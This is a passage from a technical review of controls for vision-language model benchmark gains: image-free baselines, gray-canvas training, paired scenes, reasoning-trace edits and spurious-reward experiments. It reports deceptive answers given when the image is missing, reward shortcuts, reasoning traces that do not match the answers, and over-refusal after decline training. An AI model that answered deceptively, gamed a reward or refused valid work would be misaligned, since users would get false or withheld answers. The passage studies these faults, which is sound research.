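The same correction shrinks the figures in *Mirage*. On MMMU-Pro, with four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without. The ratio of the second score to the first is 0.63 before correction and 0.45 after. For Gemini 3 Pro the ratio falls from 0.55 to 0.35, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.73 to 0.57. These are still large shares for a benchmark whose designers removed questions that text-only models could solve. *Mirage* also claims that accuracy without images always exceeded what the images added, but its own counts include an exception. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

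To get a cleaner comparison, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of MMMU-Pro and of two other benchmarks. Many of the deleted questions may have been good ones, since if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions. The filter also distorts the scores on the remaining questions. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is probably because the filter keeps only questions the model got wrong without the image, so the model is wrong again whenever the image doesn't change its answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

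A model that can answer a question from its wording might still read the answer off the image when it has one. So even with a perfect correction for chance, removing the image measures how much of the score the model could get from the wording alone. This is an upper limit on how much it did get that way only if the model behaves similarly with and without the image.

### Training without images

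To find out where gains come from, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,288 questions from Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They rewarded only correct answers. They compared four versions of the training, in which each question came with its real diagram, a caption of the diagram written by a model that had not seen the question, a plain gray canvas, or no image. They ran each version three times and tested the models on 601 new questions.

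| Training input | Accuracy with real test images | Gain | Share of the full gain | Gain with gray test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5 | – | – | – |
| Real diagram | 41.3 | +23.8 | 100% | +1.9 |
| Caption | 34.6 | +17.1 | 72% | +2.4 |
| No image | 31.2 | +13.7 | 57% | +1.5 |
| Gray canvas | 29.9 | +12.5 | 52% | +1.4 |

About half of the benchmark gain therefore appeared in models that never saw a diagram during this training. Ye and colleagues call this a blind gain. In the 7-billion-parameter model, gray-canvas training raised accuracy from 23.5% to 42.8%, and training with real diagrams raised it to 48.3%. The blind gain was thus 78% of the full gain, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%. Because each kind of training was run only once, the interval accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

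The models trained on gray canvases got better at answering questions with diagrams, but barely improved when the test images were missing (last column). A text shortcut that needs no image would have raised accuracy in both cases, so a blind gain need not come from one. Clearer formatting explains only part of the gain. On the 497 questions where the scoring program could already extract an answer from the untrained model's output, gray-canvas training still added 10.1 points, about half of the 20.0 points that training on real diagrams added.

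The model may have become better at calculating with what it reads off a diagram, which it could practice on the text of the questions, or training may have made existing skills easier to bring out without teaching anything new. The first would be an improvement in reasoning, but neither would be an improvement in perception learned from the training images. Only the difference between training on real images and training on gray ones, 11.3 points for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger one, can count as evidence that the model learned from the diagrams.

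The same control would work for DPO. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the original preference pairs and another on the same pairs with gray canvases in place of the images, then test both with real images. If the second copy gained nearly as much, better perception learned from those images could not explain the published gain.

### Paired scenes with one changed fact

Geometry3K scores mix several skills, so Ye and colleagues built tests that separate them. One of their pictures shows eight labeled points on a coordinate grid, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the right answer is −1. A second picture comes with the same question and is identical except that K8 is at (6, −1), which changes the right answer to 6.

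A model earns credit for the pair only if it gets both pictures right:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

where N is the number of pairs, and C_{j,a} and C_{j,b} are 1 if the model answers the two pictures of pair j correctly and 0 otherwise. A model that ignores the picture, and doesn't sample its answers at random, gives the same answer twice and so scores zero. This removes the need to estimate a chance level. It also makes shortcuts visible that ordinary questions hide. Without images, the open model Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy on free-form questions from ViRL, the training set in Jia and colleagues' audits, but it got none of the pairs right.

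Ye and colleagues also vary how much help the question gives. The easiest version marks K8 with an arrow, so the model only has to read off a value. A harder version names K8, so the model must find it first. The hardest version describes the point only as the lowest one, so the model must also work out which point that is.

The first test of the 3-billion-parameter models trained on Geometry3K used 1,200 pairs with marked or named targets. Pair accuracy for reading a marked value was 32.0% before training. It rose by 14.3 points after training with real diagrams and by 13.8 after training with gray canvases. A model can't learn to read a plot from gray canvases, so this result favors the view that training brought out a skill the model already had. Accuracy for finding a named point was 45.5% before training. It rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams, too little to distinguish from no change,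 and fell by 2.8 with gray canvases. The 24-point benchmark gain therefore came with almost no improvement in finding named points.

### Losing grounding while the score holds

The model's ability to find a named point declined with longer training. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model in two runs of 400 steps each, always with real diagrams. This time they also trained the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into a form the language model can use.

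| Training step | Benchmark, run 1 | Benchmark, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

Between steps 100 and 400, benchmark accuracy rose slightly in both runs, while accuracy on named points fell by 7.0 and 5.2 percentage points and ended below that of the untrained model. Both falls are too large to be due to the choice of test pairs. In the first run, 137 of the 601 benchmark answers switched between right and wrong, although the net gain was only three right answers.

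The cause is uncertain, because this recipe differed from the shorter runs in its length, trained encoder, reward and choice of questions. In the shorter runs on gray canvases, each of the three trained models failed between 45 and 51 pairs that the original model had solved. 39 of these pairs were the same in all three runs, far more than chance would produce, and the wrong answers were nearly always identical too, most often 1 instead of −1. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes. Since these errors also appear without the diagrams, the diagrams can't be their source, so training seems to have shifted the model toward certain default answers.

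The larger model did not lose this ability in the 100-step runs. With real diagrams, its accuracy on named points rose by 3.5 percentage points, and by 3.8 on a freshly generated copy of the test. With gray canvases, the changes were about one percentage point and could be noise. An outcome reward can therefore lower, preserve or improve grounding, depending on the model and the training recipe, and the benchmark score can't be used to tell which has happened. Because this measure of grounding compares coordinates with the picture's known contents, it avoids the errors of the model judges that scored grounding in Kancheti and colleagues' training runs.

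### A task that requires looking

If a model can earn reward without using the image, training won't necessarily improve its use of the image. Ye and colleagues tested this idea by building training questions that can't be answered without the image. They generated 720 pairs of images, each showing 8 or 12 points. For each image, they asked for a coordinate of a described point and, in a separate question, for that point's label, making 2,880 questions in total. In a third of the pairs the target moves, in another third a different point becomes the target, and in the rest the image changes but the answer doesn't. Without the image, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model got only 133 of 46,080 attempts right, or 0.3%.

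Questions must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of responses. If a response is right with probability p, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

At p = 0.5, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers to a question is 94%. At the blind success rate of 0.3%, it is about 1.5%, so a model that ignores the image almost never gets a signal about which answers are right. For 93% of the questions, the untrained model gave both right and wrong answers when it had the image, and the question was easier with the image than without it.

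Training used standard GRPO, with half of the reward for the right answer and half for the format. Nothing was given for the reasoning trace or for using the image. On new scenes with 20 points, more than any scene in training, accuracy at finding described points rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100, a total gain of 45 percentage points (95% interval 36.5 to 54). A run with a different random seed reached 89.5%.

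This gain in skill is real and came from an outcome reward alone, and the controls rule out most other explanations. Memorized answers can't explain it because the test scenes were new. A text shortcut can't either, because the trained model got none of 200 questions right when the test images were gray. To test the effect of the training images, Ye and colleagues repeated the first 30 training steps with gray canvases, and again with real images plus a caption that often revealed the answer. The table shows averages over the three random seeds that all versions share.

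| Training input | Right answers during training, step 30 | Described points found, 20-point scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 42.5 |
| Gray canvas | 2–5% | 39.5 |
| Real image and caption | 97–99% | 54.5 |
| Real image | 97–99% | 74.8 |

The model trained on gray canvases learned the required format perfectly but gained nothing, so learning the format doesn't explain the gains from training on images. This comparison is imperfect because the gray-canvas model also earned very little reward for right answers. The model trained with captions avoids this problem, since it earned as much reward as the model trained with images alone. Yet it gained only 12 points instead of 32, and it reached at most 65.5% even with a caption at test time. A text shortcut in the training questions kept the model from learning much of what it could have learned about using images, and the training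 reward didn't reveal this.

The skill carried over to questions that the model had not trained on. In the same 20-point scenes, accuracy at reading marked points rose from 61.0% to 89.0%, and accuracy at finding named points rose from 62.0% to 95.0%. On the older set of 600 pairs with named points, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. But on marked plots and tables in other visual formats, it changed by at most 5.3 points, so the improvement may be largely specific to coordinate scenes.

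The experiment shows that a program that checks only final answers can teach a visual skill if the questions can't be answered without it. It doesn't show that written reasoning improved, because Ye and colleagues limited answers in this test to 32 tokens, which leaves room for little more than the answer itself.

Training only on these scenes lowered accuracy on held-out questions from ViRL from 50.9% to 41.9%, with most of the drop on multiple-choice questions. Training on a mixture with one third constructed scenes avoided this drop, scoring 51.9%, and still produced more than 80% of the gain in finding described points. Training for the same number of steps on ordinary questions alone raised accuracy on ViRL to 54.8% but did not change the model's ability to find described points in 20-point scenes.

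### Declining when the image is missing

When a model lacks the image it needs, its response should acknowledge this, and developers have begun to test for it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model, includes a version of CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with every chart removed. A classifier marked 9% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing inputs and rewarded responses that acknowledged it couldn't complete them.

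The improvement did not last. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), GPT-5.2 tried to answer CharXiv questions without the chart 88.8% of the time when the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as giving only an integer, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributed part of the increase to the new model following such rules more strictly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose under lenient rules, from 34.1% to 54%. Accuracy on CharXiv with the charts and a programming tool still improved from 80.3% to 88.7% between the two models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*.

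The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is broader. OpenAI took recent user conversations, had the new model write the last response again, and estimated how often it was deceptive. Such an average can hide a problem that arises only when an image is missing. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of ordinary traffic, even though it did poorly without charts. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead measures whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images.

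Other studies found that models decline to answer without an image more often than *Mirage* suggests. A student project described in CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* collected about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions with no image attached. The models declined 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. In *Seeing Is Solving*, which tested visual mathematics, models without the image mostly refused and were rarely right by chance. Differences in prompts probably explain some of the disagreement. Asadi and colleagues saw fewer mirages in chat apps than through the programming interfaces that benchmarks use, until they added a line stating that the message had one attachment.

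Declining can also be taught directly. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, start from the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. They show that the best model that ignores the image does worse on this loss than the best model that uses it by exactly

$$I(A;V\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V)$$

Seeing the image V lowers the best achievable average loss by the information V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known, H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V). If the image settles a yes-or-no question and the text gives no hint, seeing it lowers the loss by 0.69 nats on average. If the text already makes one answer 90% likely, the reduction is only 0.33 nats. The easier an answer is to guess from the text, the weaker the training incentive to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no examples in which the image is missing and the model should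 decline to answer.

Their remedy has two stages. The first trains the connection between the vision encoder and the language model to match each question with its own image rather than with others. The second shows the model each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trains it to give the answer with the right image and refuse with the others. Across ten base models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. None of the remaining mirages were on blank images, and most were on wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a particular contrast between images rules out models that ignore the images, but when they trained with that exact contrast, mirages stayed about as common as before. In their ablations, the improvement came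 from the blank and wrong images in the training data.

The method also made models refuse questions they should have answered. In four runs, one model refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions that came with the right image. A developer who measured only mirages would miss these refusals.

Teaching a model to decline when the image is missing also makes it harder to detect shortcuts by removing images. Such a model scores near zero on a benchmark without images, so its corrected ratio looks ideal, yet it may still answer from the question's wording once it recognizes that a suitable image is present. Paired scenes avoid this problem because both images are valid, so the model has no reason to decline.

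## Changing the text the model reasons from

Researchers can measure how much an answer depends on an image by changing or removing the image. They can test causal faithfulness similarly, by editing the reasoning trace and leaving the image alone. If the trace determines the answer, planting a mistake in it should usually change the answer. A false caption next to the image should make no difference if the image determines the answer. Most of the multimodal models below learned to write traces through reinforcement learning, and none of the studies isolates the effect of preference optimization.

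Suppose a researcher begins a model's trace on the laps question with the false statement that 55 is the number that occurs most often, then lets the model write the rest. Three outcomes matter.

| Rest of the trace | Answer | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on the false sentence and concludes 55 | 55 | The text steered the answer |
| Checks the table again and concludes 53 | 53 | The model corrected the error, and its answer may depend on its trace |
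| Builds on the false sentence and concludes 55 | 53 | The answer did not come from the trace |

The second and third outcomes earn the same benchmark score.

### Answering without a trace

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (February 2026, revised in May), Apple researchers tested three kinds of edit on five open models. The models were SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial, all trained by other groups from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The main tests were five benchmarks on counting and spatial relations.

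The first edit suppresses the reasoning by giving the model a finished trace that contains only a remark that this should be the final answer. Across the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one, with an average change of +0.4 points. ViGoRL-Spatial improved on all five benchmarks. The largest gain, 6.2 points for SpaceR, came on a set of about 310 questions written to require at least two reasoning steps, where one would expect a trace to help most. On three broader benchmarks, the effects were larger but still mixed. On one of these, which covers everyday scenes, Vision-R1 gained 4.2 points without its reasoning and VLAA-Thinker lost 6.4.

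These models therefore didn't need a written trace for most of their accuracy on spatial questions. None of the five scored higher than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on average across the five spatial benchmarks, so there was little gain to explain. But the test doesn't show that a model ignores its trace when it writes one, because it might be able to reach the same answer with or without it.

Suppressing the trace made the models less certain. The Apple team measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible answers. Entropy rose in every case they reported, for example from 0.15 to 4.13 for Video-R1 on CV-Bench. Some of the increase may have occurred because the prompt was unfamiliar. Still, writing a trace made the models more confident without reliably making them more accurate.

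### Wrong captions and wrong opening thoughts

The other two edits insert a wrong answer, picked at random from the options, as if it were true. If the question is how many chairs are in a picture, a false caption before the question might state that there are five. A wrong opening thought puts the same claim at the start of the model's own trace.

Both edits lowered accuracy substantially. The empty caption "This is an image" left accuracy almost unchanged, and correct captions and correct opening thoughts raised it, so extra text alone did not cause the drop. Adding a warning that the caption could be wrong recovered some of the loss when the caption was false, but lowered accuracy when it was correct. The models therefore seem to have responded to the expression of doubt rather than checking the caption against the image. Offering "I'm not sure" as an option did not help.

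The effect also appears when the answer is a location. In another test, models drew a box around a described object after reading that it was on the opposite side of the picture from its true position. SpaceR's average overlap with the correct box fell by 39% after a false caption and by 80% after a wrong opening thought. Video-R1's overlap fell more after the caption (52%) than after the opening thought (19%), so testing one kind of edit can't replace testing the other.

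The Apple team then had a judge model, Qwen3-32B, compare each trace's final conclusion with the answer. They call this faithfulness, but note that it measures consistency and not what caused the answer. In many cases where a model answered correctly after a wrong opening thought, its trace still supported the wrong option. In one example, SpaceR's trace starts with the false claim that some yellow apples are at the top of the picture. The model then divides the image into four imaginary boxes, places the apples in the top one, and concludes that they are at the top, but correctly answers "bottom right".

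The models that were most robust to wrong thoughts were also the most inconsistent, even on unedited questions. The judge somewhat overstated this inconsistency, rating 65.3% of 600 responses consistent, compared with 70.8% by human majority vote. That bias is too small to account for the pattern.

These results are hard to interpret because a model can stay accurate by ignoring a wrong thought, in which case its written trace didn't determine that answer. Following the wrong thought makes the model get more questions wrong, but it is better evidence that its answers depend on its traces.

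SpaceR and Vision-R1 illustrate the two cases. Before the edit, SpaceR usually gave the right option a higher probability on questions it still answered correctly after the wrong thought than on questions it then got wrong. This was true for 94.5% of pairs made up of one question from each group. For Vision-R1 the figure was 63.7%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Whatever made SpaceR confident in the right answer before the edit usually still decided the answer afterward, while Vision-R1's answers depended more on the planted text.

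A model can avoid the dilemma by correcting the error in writing, as in the second row of the table above. The open models did this only occasionally. In one trace that began by placing a boat far from some potted plants, Vision-R1 wrote "wait", noted a contradiction and concluded that they were next to each other. Other corrections relied on general knowledge, such as that kites usually fly high, rather than on the image.

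Preference optimization involves the same tension. Kong and colleagues added a loss to DPO that trains the model to give the right answer a lower probability after a damaged trace than after a good one. If this works, answers depend more on traces, but a mistake planted in a trace may then cause more wrong answers unless the model also learns to correct it.

### Accuracy and consistency during training

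To see how these behaviors develop, the Apple team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on three sets of questions. The first had 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. The second added 2,100 geometry problems. The third used the same questions as the second, but 40% of the time a spatial or counting question came with a caption or opening thought, half true and half false. The team included true ones so that the model couldn't succeed by distrusting all added text. The reward was 1 for a right answer in the correct format and 0.1 for a wrong answer in that format.

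Accuracy rose with all three sets, with and without misleading text. But the share of responses that were both right and consistent generally fell, even on unedited questions, as in the audits of other training runs described earlier. The misleading examples made the model much more robust to false captions, bringing its accuracy with them close to its accuracy on unedited questions. They helped less against wrong opening thoughts and did not stop the decline in consistency.

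Comparisons between the three sets are tentative because changing the random seed sometimes affected the results more than changing the training questions did. The evidence is stronger for the rise in accuracy and the drift in consistency, since both appeared with every set.

Next, the team gave credit for a right answer only if Qwen3 judged the trace consistent with it. On ordinary questions this kept traces and answers aligned, and it generally raised the share of responses that were both right and consistent. But the model came to rely too heavily on misleading text. When the team combined this reward with the added captions and thoughts, training became unstable and often collapsed.

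They suggest that the combined reward favored copying, because repeating a true caption is an easy way to be both correct and consistent and so earn full credit. The combined reward also removed an incentive for robustness. The ordinary reward gave full credit to a response that ignored a wrong opening thought and answered correctly, but the combined reward did so only if the trace also corrected that thought, which the model rarely did.

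One test question asks what lies between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The answer is carrot sticks, but a false caption says celery sticks. The model trained with misleading examples alone described the scene again and answered correctly. The model trained with both methods wrote one sentence repeating the caption and answered "celery sticks", which was wrong but consistent with its trace.

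### Closed models

The Apple team also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four lost less accuracy to misleading text than the open models did, and their traces agreed with their answers much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was the most accurate and most robust on every benchmark. A model can therefore be robust to misleading text without its traces being inconsistent with its answers.

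These models still made mistakes, though not always because they misread the image. When told that a picture showed two cats, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one as a reflection and answered "one." When told that another picture showed no bananas, it counted four in its reasoning trace, but treated the question as a test of following a premise and answered "zero." An accuracy score alone would not distinguish the second response from a failure of vision.

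The comparison between closed and open models has a weakness, because the team could write the first words of an open model's trace but could only instruct a closed model to begin with them. The closed models therefore received the wrong thought as part of the user's request.

### One false sentence in the model's own trace

Where a false claim appears matters a great deal. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested ten open reasoning models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on 3,000 questions about natural scenes, charts and mathematics problems shown as page images. One question asks the color of a tennis player's shorts, which are black in the photograph. The photograph is left unchanged, but the trace opens with the sentence "The tennis player's shorts are blue."

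The design separates the effect of a false claim from the effect of adding any sentence. Lyu and colleagues also ran each question with no added sentence, with a neutral one about examining the image carefully, and with a true one. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both with no added sentence and with the true one. They also repeated the test with a written description, data table or problem text in place of the image. The table shows averages over the ten models, in percent.

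| Outcome | Natural scenes | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a neutral sentence | 94.3 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Right after a false sentence | 49.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 |
| Gives the answer the false sentence implies | 46.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Right after a false sentence, with text instead of the image | 86 | 79 | 87 |

One false sentence thus turned about half of the right answers on natural scenes into wrong ones. Models corrected the error more easily on charts and mathematics, perhaps because a false number clashes with other printed values, while blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. The averages hide large differences between models. On natural scenes, Gemma-4-26B still answered 84.0% correctly and ERNIE-4.5-VL only 16.2%. InternVL3.5-8B, which went through preference optimization before reinforcement learning, reached 46.0%, but the test can't show what either stage contributed.

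Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the failures. Even on natural-scene questions where a model had given the right answer a probability above 0.99, the average correction rate was only 47.5%. The models can revise what they have written, since most did so readily when the evidence was text. Correction improved slowly with model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate on natural scenes was 37% at both 4 and 9 billion parameters and 50% at 35 billion.

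Starting the false sentence with "Looking at the image" made almost every model even less likely to correct it. The models checked the picture less after this phrase, even though such phrases might reassure a human reader that they had checked it.

Moving the incorrect sentence from the reasoning trace to the user's prompt had opposite effects on two models. On natural scenes, Kimi-VL-A3B's correction rate rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. This makes the closed-model results harder to interpret, because a test that puts a wrong thought in the prompt may measure deference to the user more than trust in the model's own reasoning.

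### Why the models fail to correct it

The models usually kept attending to the image when they accepted the false claim, so a loss of attention does not seem to be the general explanation. Lyu and colleagues replayed recorded traces and measured attention, the weight that a model's internal layers give to each part of the input, over the 100 tokens after the planted sentence. When a model accepted the claim, the image received at least 74% as much attention as when the model recovered, and usually about the same amount. Attention also concentrated on the object in question. In MiMo-VL-7B, it was 3.9 times as dense there as in the rest of the image when the model accepted the claim, and 3.8 times when it recovered. InternVL3.5-8B was an exception, with attention 1.5 times as dense when it accepted the claim and 3.1 times when it recovered.

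Attention to the image is only an indirect sign that a model uses it, so the team also tried increasing that attention. In two models, this changed the correction rate by −2.7 to +4.7 points. Too little attention to the image is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

The traces suggest a different problem, because in a sample of 3,000, those that ended in the false answer almost never mentioned a conflict with the image. This mostly describes the failure without explaining it, but later experiments suggest that models can learn to check. Adding a sentence about checking the claim against the image raised correction on natural scenes by 2 to 15 points for all ten models, but it also made some models doubt true statements. With the added sentence, Qwen3.6-35B correctly answered only 79.6% of the chart questions it had previously solved with the same true statement.

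Supervised fine-tuning worked better. Lyu and colleagues trained two models on traces that check a false opening sentence and reach the right answer. As a control, they trained copies of the models on the same questions with true opening sentences. On new questions, InternVL3.5-8B's overall correction rate rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, compared with 69.6% for the control. The improvement carried over to sentences starting with "Looking at the image", which were not in the training data. Preference optimization could target the same skill with pairs that rank a trace correcting a false sentence above one accepting it, but Lyu and colleagues did not try this.

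Robustness of the kind seen in SpaceR was uncommon in these results. Among 24,451 responses to a false sentence, 2,914 had traces that explicitly reached the false answer, and 742 of those still ended with the right one. Those 742 were fewer than one in 20 of all the corrected answers, so open models can resist a false claim without contradicting their own conclusions. However, more than half of the recoveries in the sample were silent, meaning that the model used the true fact without correcting the false sentence. The answer was right and matched the trace's conclusion, but the trace still contained a false statement about the image.

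### Wrong pictures inside the trace

Some models zoom in on parts of the image as they reason, so their traces contain enlarged crops as well as text. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) edited the traces of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They either inserted small mistakes into the text or replaced each crop with one from a different part of the image.

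| Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.2 | −0.8 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* Bench | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.5 | −0.1 |

Both benchmarks ask about small details in large images, where zooming in should help. Yet wrong crops produced no change distinguishable from chance. Liu and colleagues blame the training reward, which encouraged the models to use crops whether or not the crops showed anything relevant.

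The experiment may understate how much the crops mattered. When the team replaced a crop, they kept the text of the trace, including anything the model had written after seeing the correct crop. If the model had already noted that a sign was red, a wrong crop would not erase that note. The model also had the original image. The paper describes the test as a diagnostic probe, not strict causal identification.

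Their remedy adds a reward for useful crops to the usual GRPO rewards for accuracy and format:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m$$

Here r_s is 1 if another model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The size term r_m is the average amount of cropped image across the group of responses, divided by the amount in this response, so a response that crops half the average amount gets twice the bonus. α sets the weight of the bonus. Without the size term, models could pass the check by cropping nearly the whole image.

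After this training, the crops were sufficient to answer the question 75.9% of the time on V* Bench, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. Wrong crops now lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, or only seven of 191 answers, while wrong text lowered it by 17.8 points. It is easier to get better visual evidence into a trace than to make the answers depend on that evidence. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between these measures and accuracy.

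### From edited traces to ordinary ones

Text-only models seem to cope better with edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took mathematics, science and logic problems that nine open models could all solve and edited the models' reasoning traces. They made seven kinds of change, including false facts, random characters and text from Wikipedia, at five points in each trace, and sampled eight continuations each time. The models usually reached the right answer in a majority of continuations. Larger models did better, and early edits did more damage. The rates aren't directly comparable with those for multimodal models, but they fit the finding that models check claims against text more easily than against images.

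Recovery often involved phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and irrelevant or false text could more than triple the length of a trace. A model may recover because of what it writes next, which is another reason not to treat robustness as proof that a trace is unfaithful.

Accuracy also fell when another model paraphrased a trace while keeping its meaning, apparently because the paraphrase removed expressions of doubt. A change in the answer after an edit therefore doesn't prove that the *content* of the trace mattered. Neutral and true sentences, like those Lyu and colleagues used, help rule out the possibility that the edit changed the answer for some other reason.

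Even a well-controlled edit is weak evidence of how the model produced an unedited trace. If a model follows a planted error, its text can influence its answer, but on ordinary questions it might still settle on the answer before writing the reasoning. If it ignores the error, it may have discounted that sentence because it didn't write it, while relying on the sentences it did write. Or the model may have had two ways to reach the answer, each sufficient alone. A model that recognizes 53 directly from the image and also counts correctly will still answer 53 if someone corrupts the count, but this doesn't show that counting plays no role when the trace is unedited.

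The relevant comparison for a benchmark gain is between a model before and after DPO training. Researchers could insert the same true, neutral and false sentences into the reasoning traces of both versions, using questions that both can solve. If the trained version followed the false sentences less often but did not correct them in writing more often, its answers would have become less dependent on its traces.

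Researchers cited in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) disagree about how much written reasoning traces matter. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares traces to mumbling that jogs the memory. His lab found that replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't hurt performance on a formal reasoning task. Weiyan Shi, who co-wrote a study of open models, reported that 30% to 60% of their reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces. By contrast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. He attributes the model failures in an earlier Apple study to a training quirk that newer models don't have.

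The two sides may partly be describing different tasks. A model that can answer a spatial question immediately has little need for its trace, but it may be unable to complete a long proof without intermediate steps. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also agreed that failures found in small open models may not occur in the newest systems. Outsiders can't easily check this by editing those systems' traces, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish them in raw form.

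## Uninformative rewards, fresh questions and repeated sampling

Some checks on a benchmark gain don't require reasoning traces, so outsiders can apply a few of them even to systems whose traces are private. Researchers can train with a meaningless reward, test on questions written after the model's release, ask each question many times, or calculate how much a score could vary by chance. Each check can rule out some rival explanations of a gain, but none can show that a trace is sound, because a model can answer correctly every time, even on new questions, using a method that doesn't justify its answers. Most of the evidence comes from RLVR on text-only mathematics.

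| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless reward | That training would have raised the score whatever it rewarded | Text shortcuts, better perception |
| Same answer extraction before and after | Clearer formatting | All other explanations |
| New questions | Memorized answers | Text shortcuts that also work on new questions |
| Requiring several right answers in a row | Lucky guesses | Any repeatable shortcut |
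| Error bars and repeated training runs | Chance | Every systematic explanation |

### Training on a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only mathematics model, with GRPO and varied only the reward. The first version rewarded correct answers. The second rewarded responses at random, regardless of content. The third rewarded any response that put something in the final-answer box. The fourth used only questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that wrong answer. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 from a starting accuracy of 49.4%.

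| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the box | 13.8 |

The coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the usual gain. A 20-point rise in this model's accuracy would therefore be no evidence that a new reward had helped. The coin flip and the wrong answers barely improved models from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes made them worse, so Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several families.

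Part of the gain came from a change in how the model wrote its solutions. Before training, it reasoned in Python code, which it could not run, in 65% of its responses. After training with meaningless rewards, it did so in more than 90%. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. If those two rates had stayed the same, a complete switch to code would have raised accuracy by 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%, which is little more than half of the gain from coin-flip rewards.

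The result for wrong answers is weaker than it looks. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 16.4% were actually right, for example because a problem had more than one valid answer. They removed these and trained the same model on the rest. It scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on right answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for using the box. In another run, they used a random whole number as the "right" answer to each problem, and accuracy fell below the untrained model's. This is consistent with the coin-flip result, because a coin flip rewards half of all responses, while almost none match a random number.

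### Remembered questions and new ones

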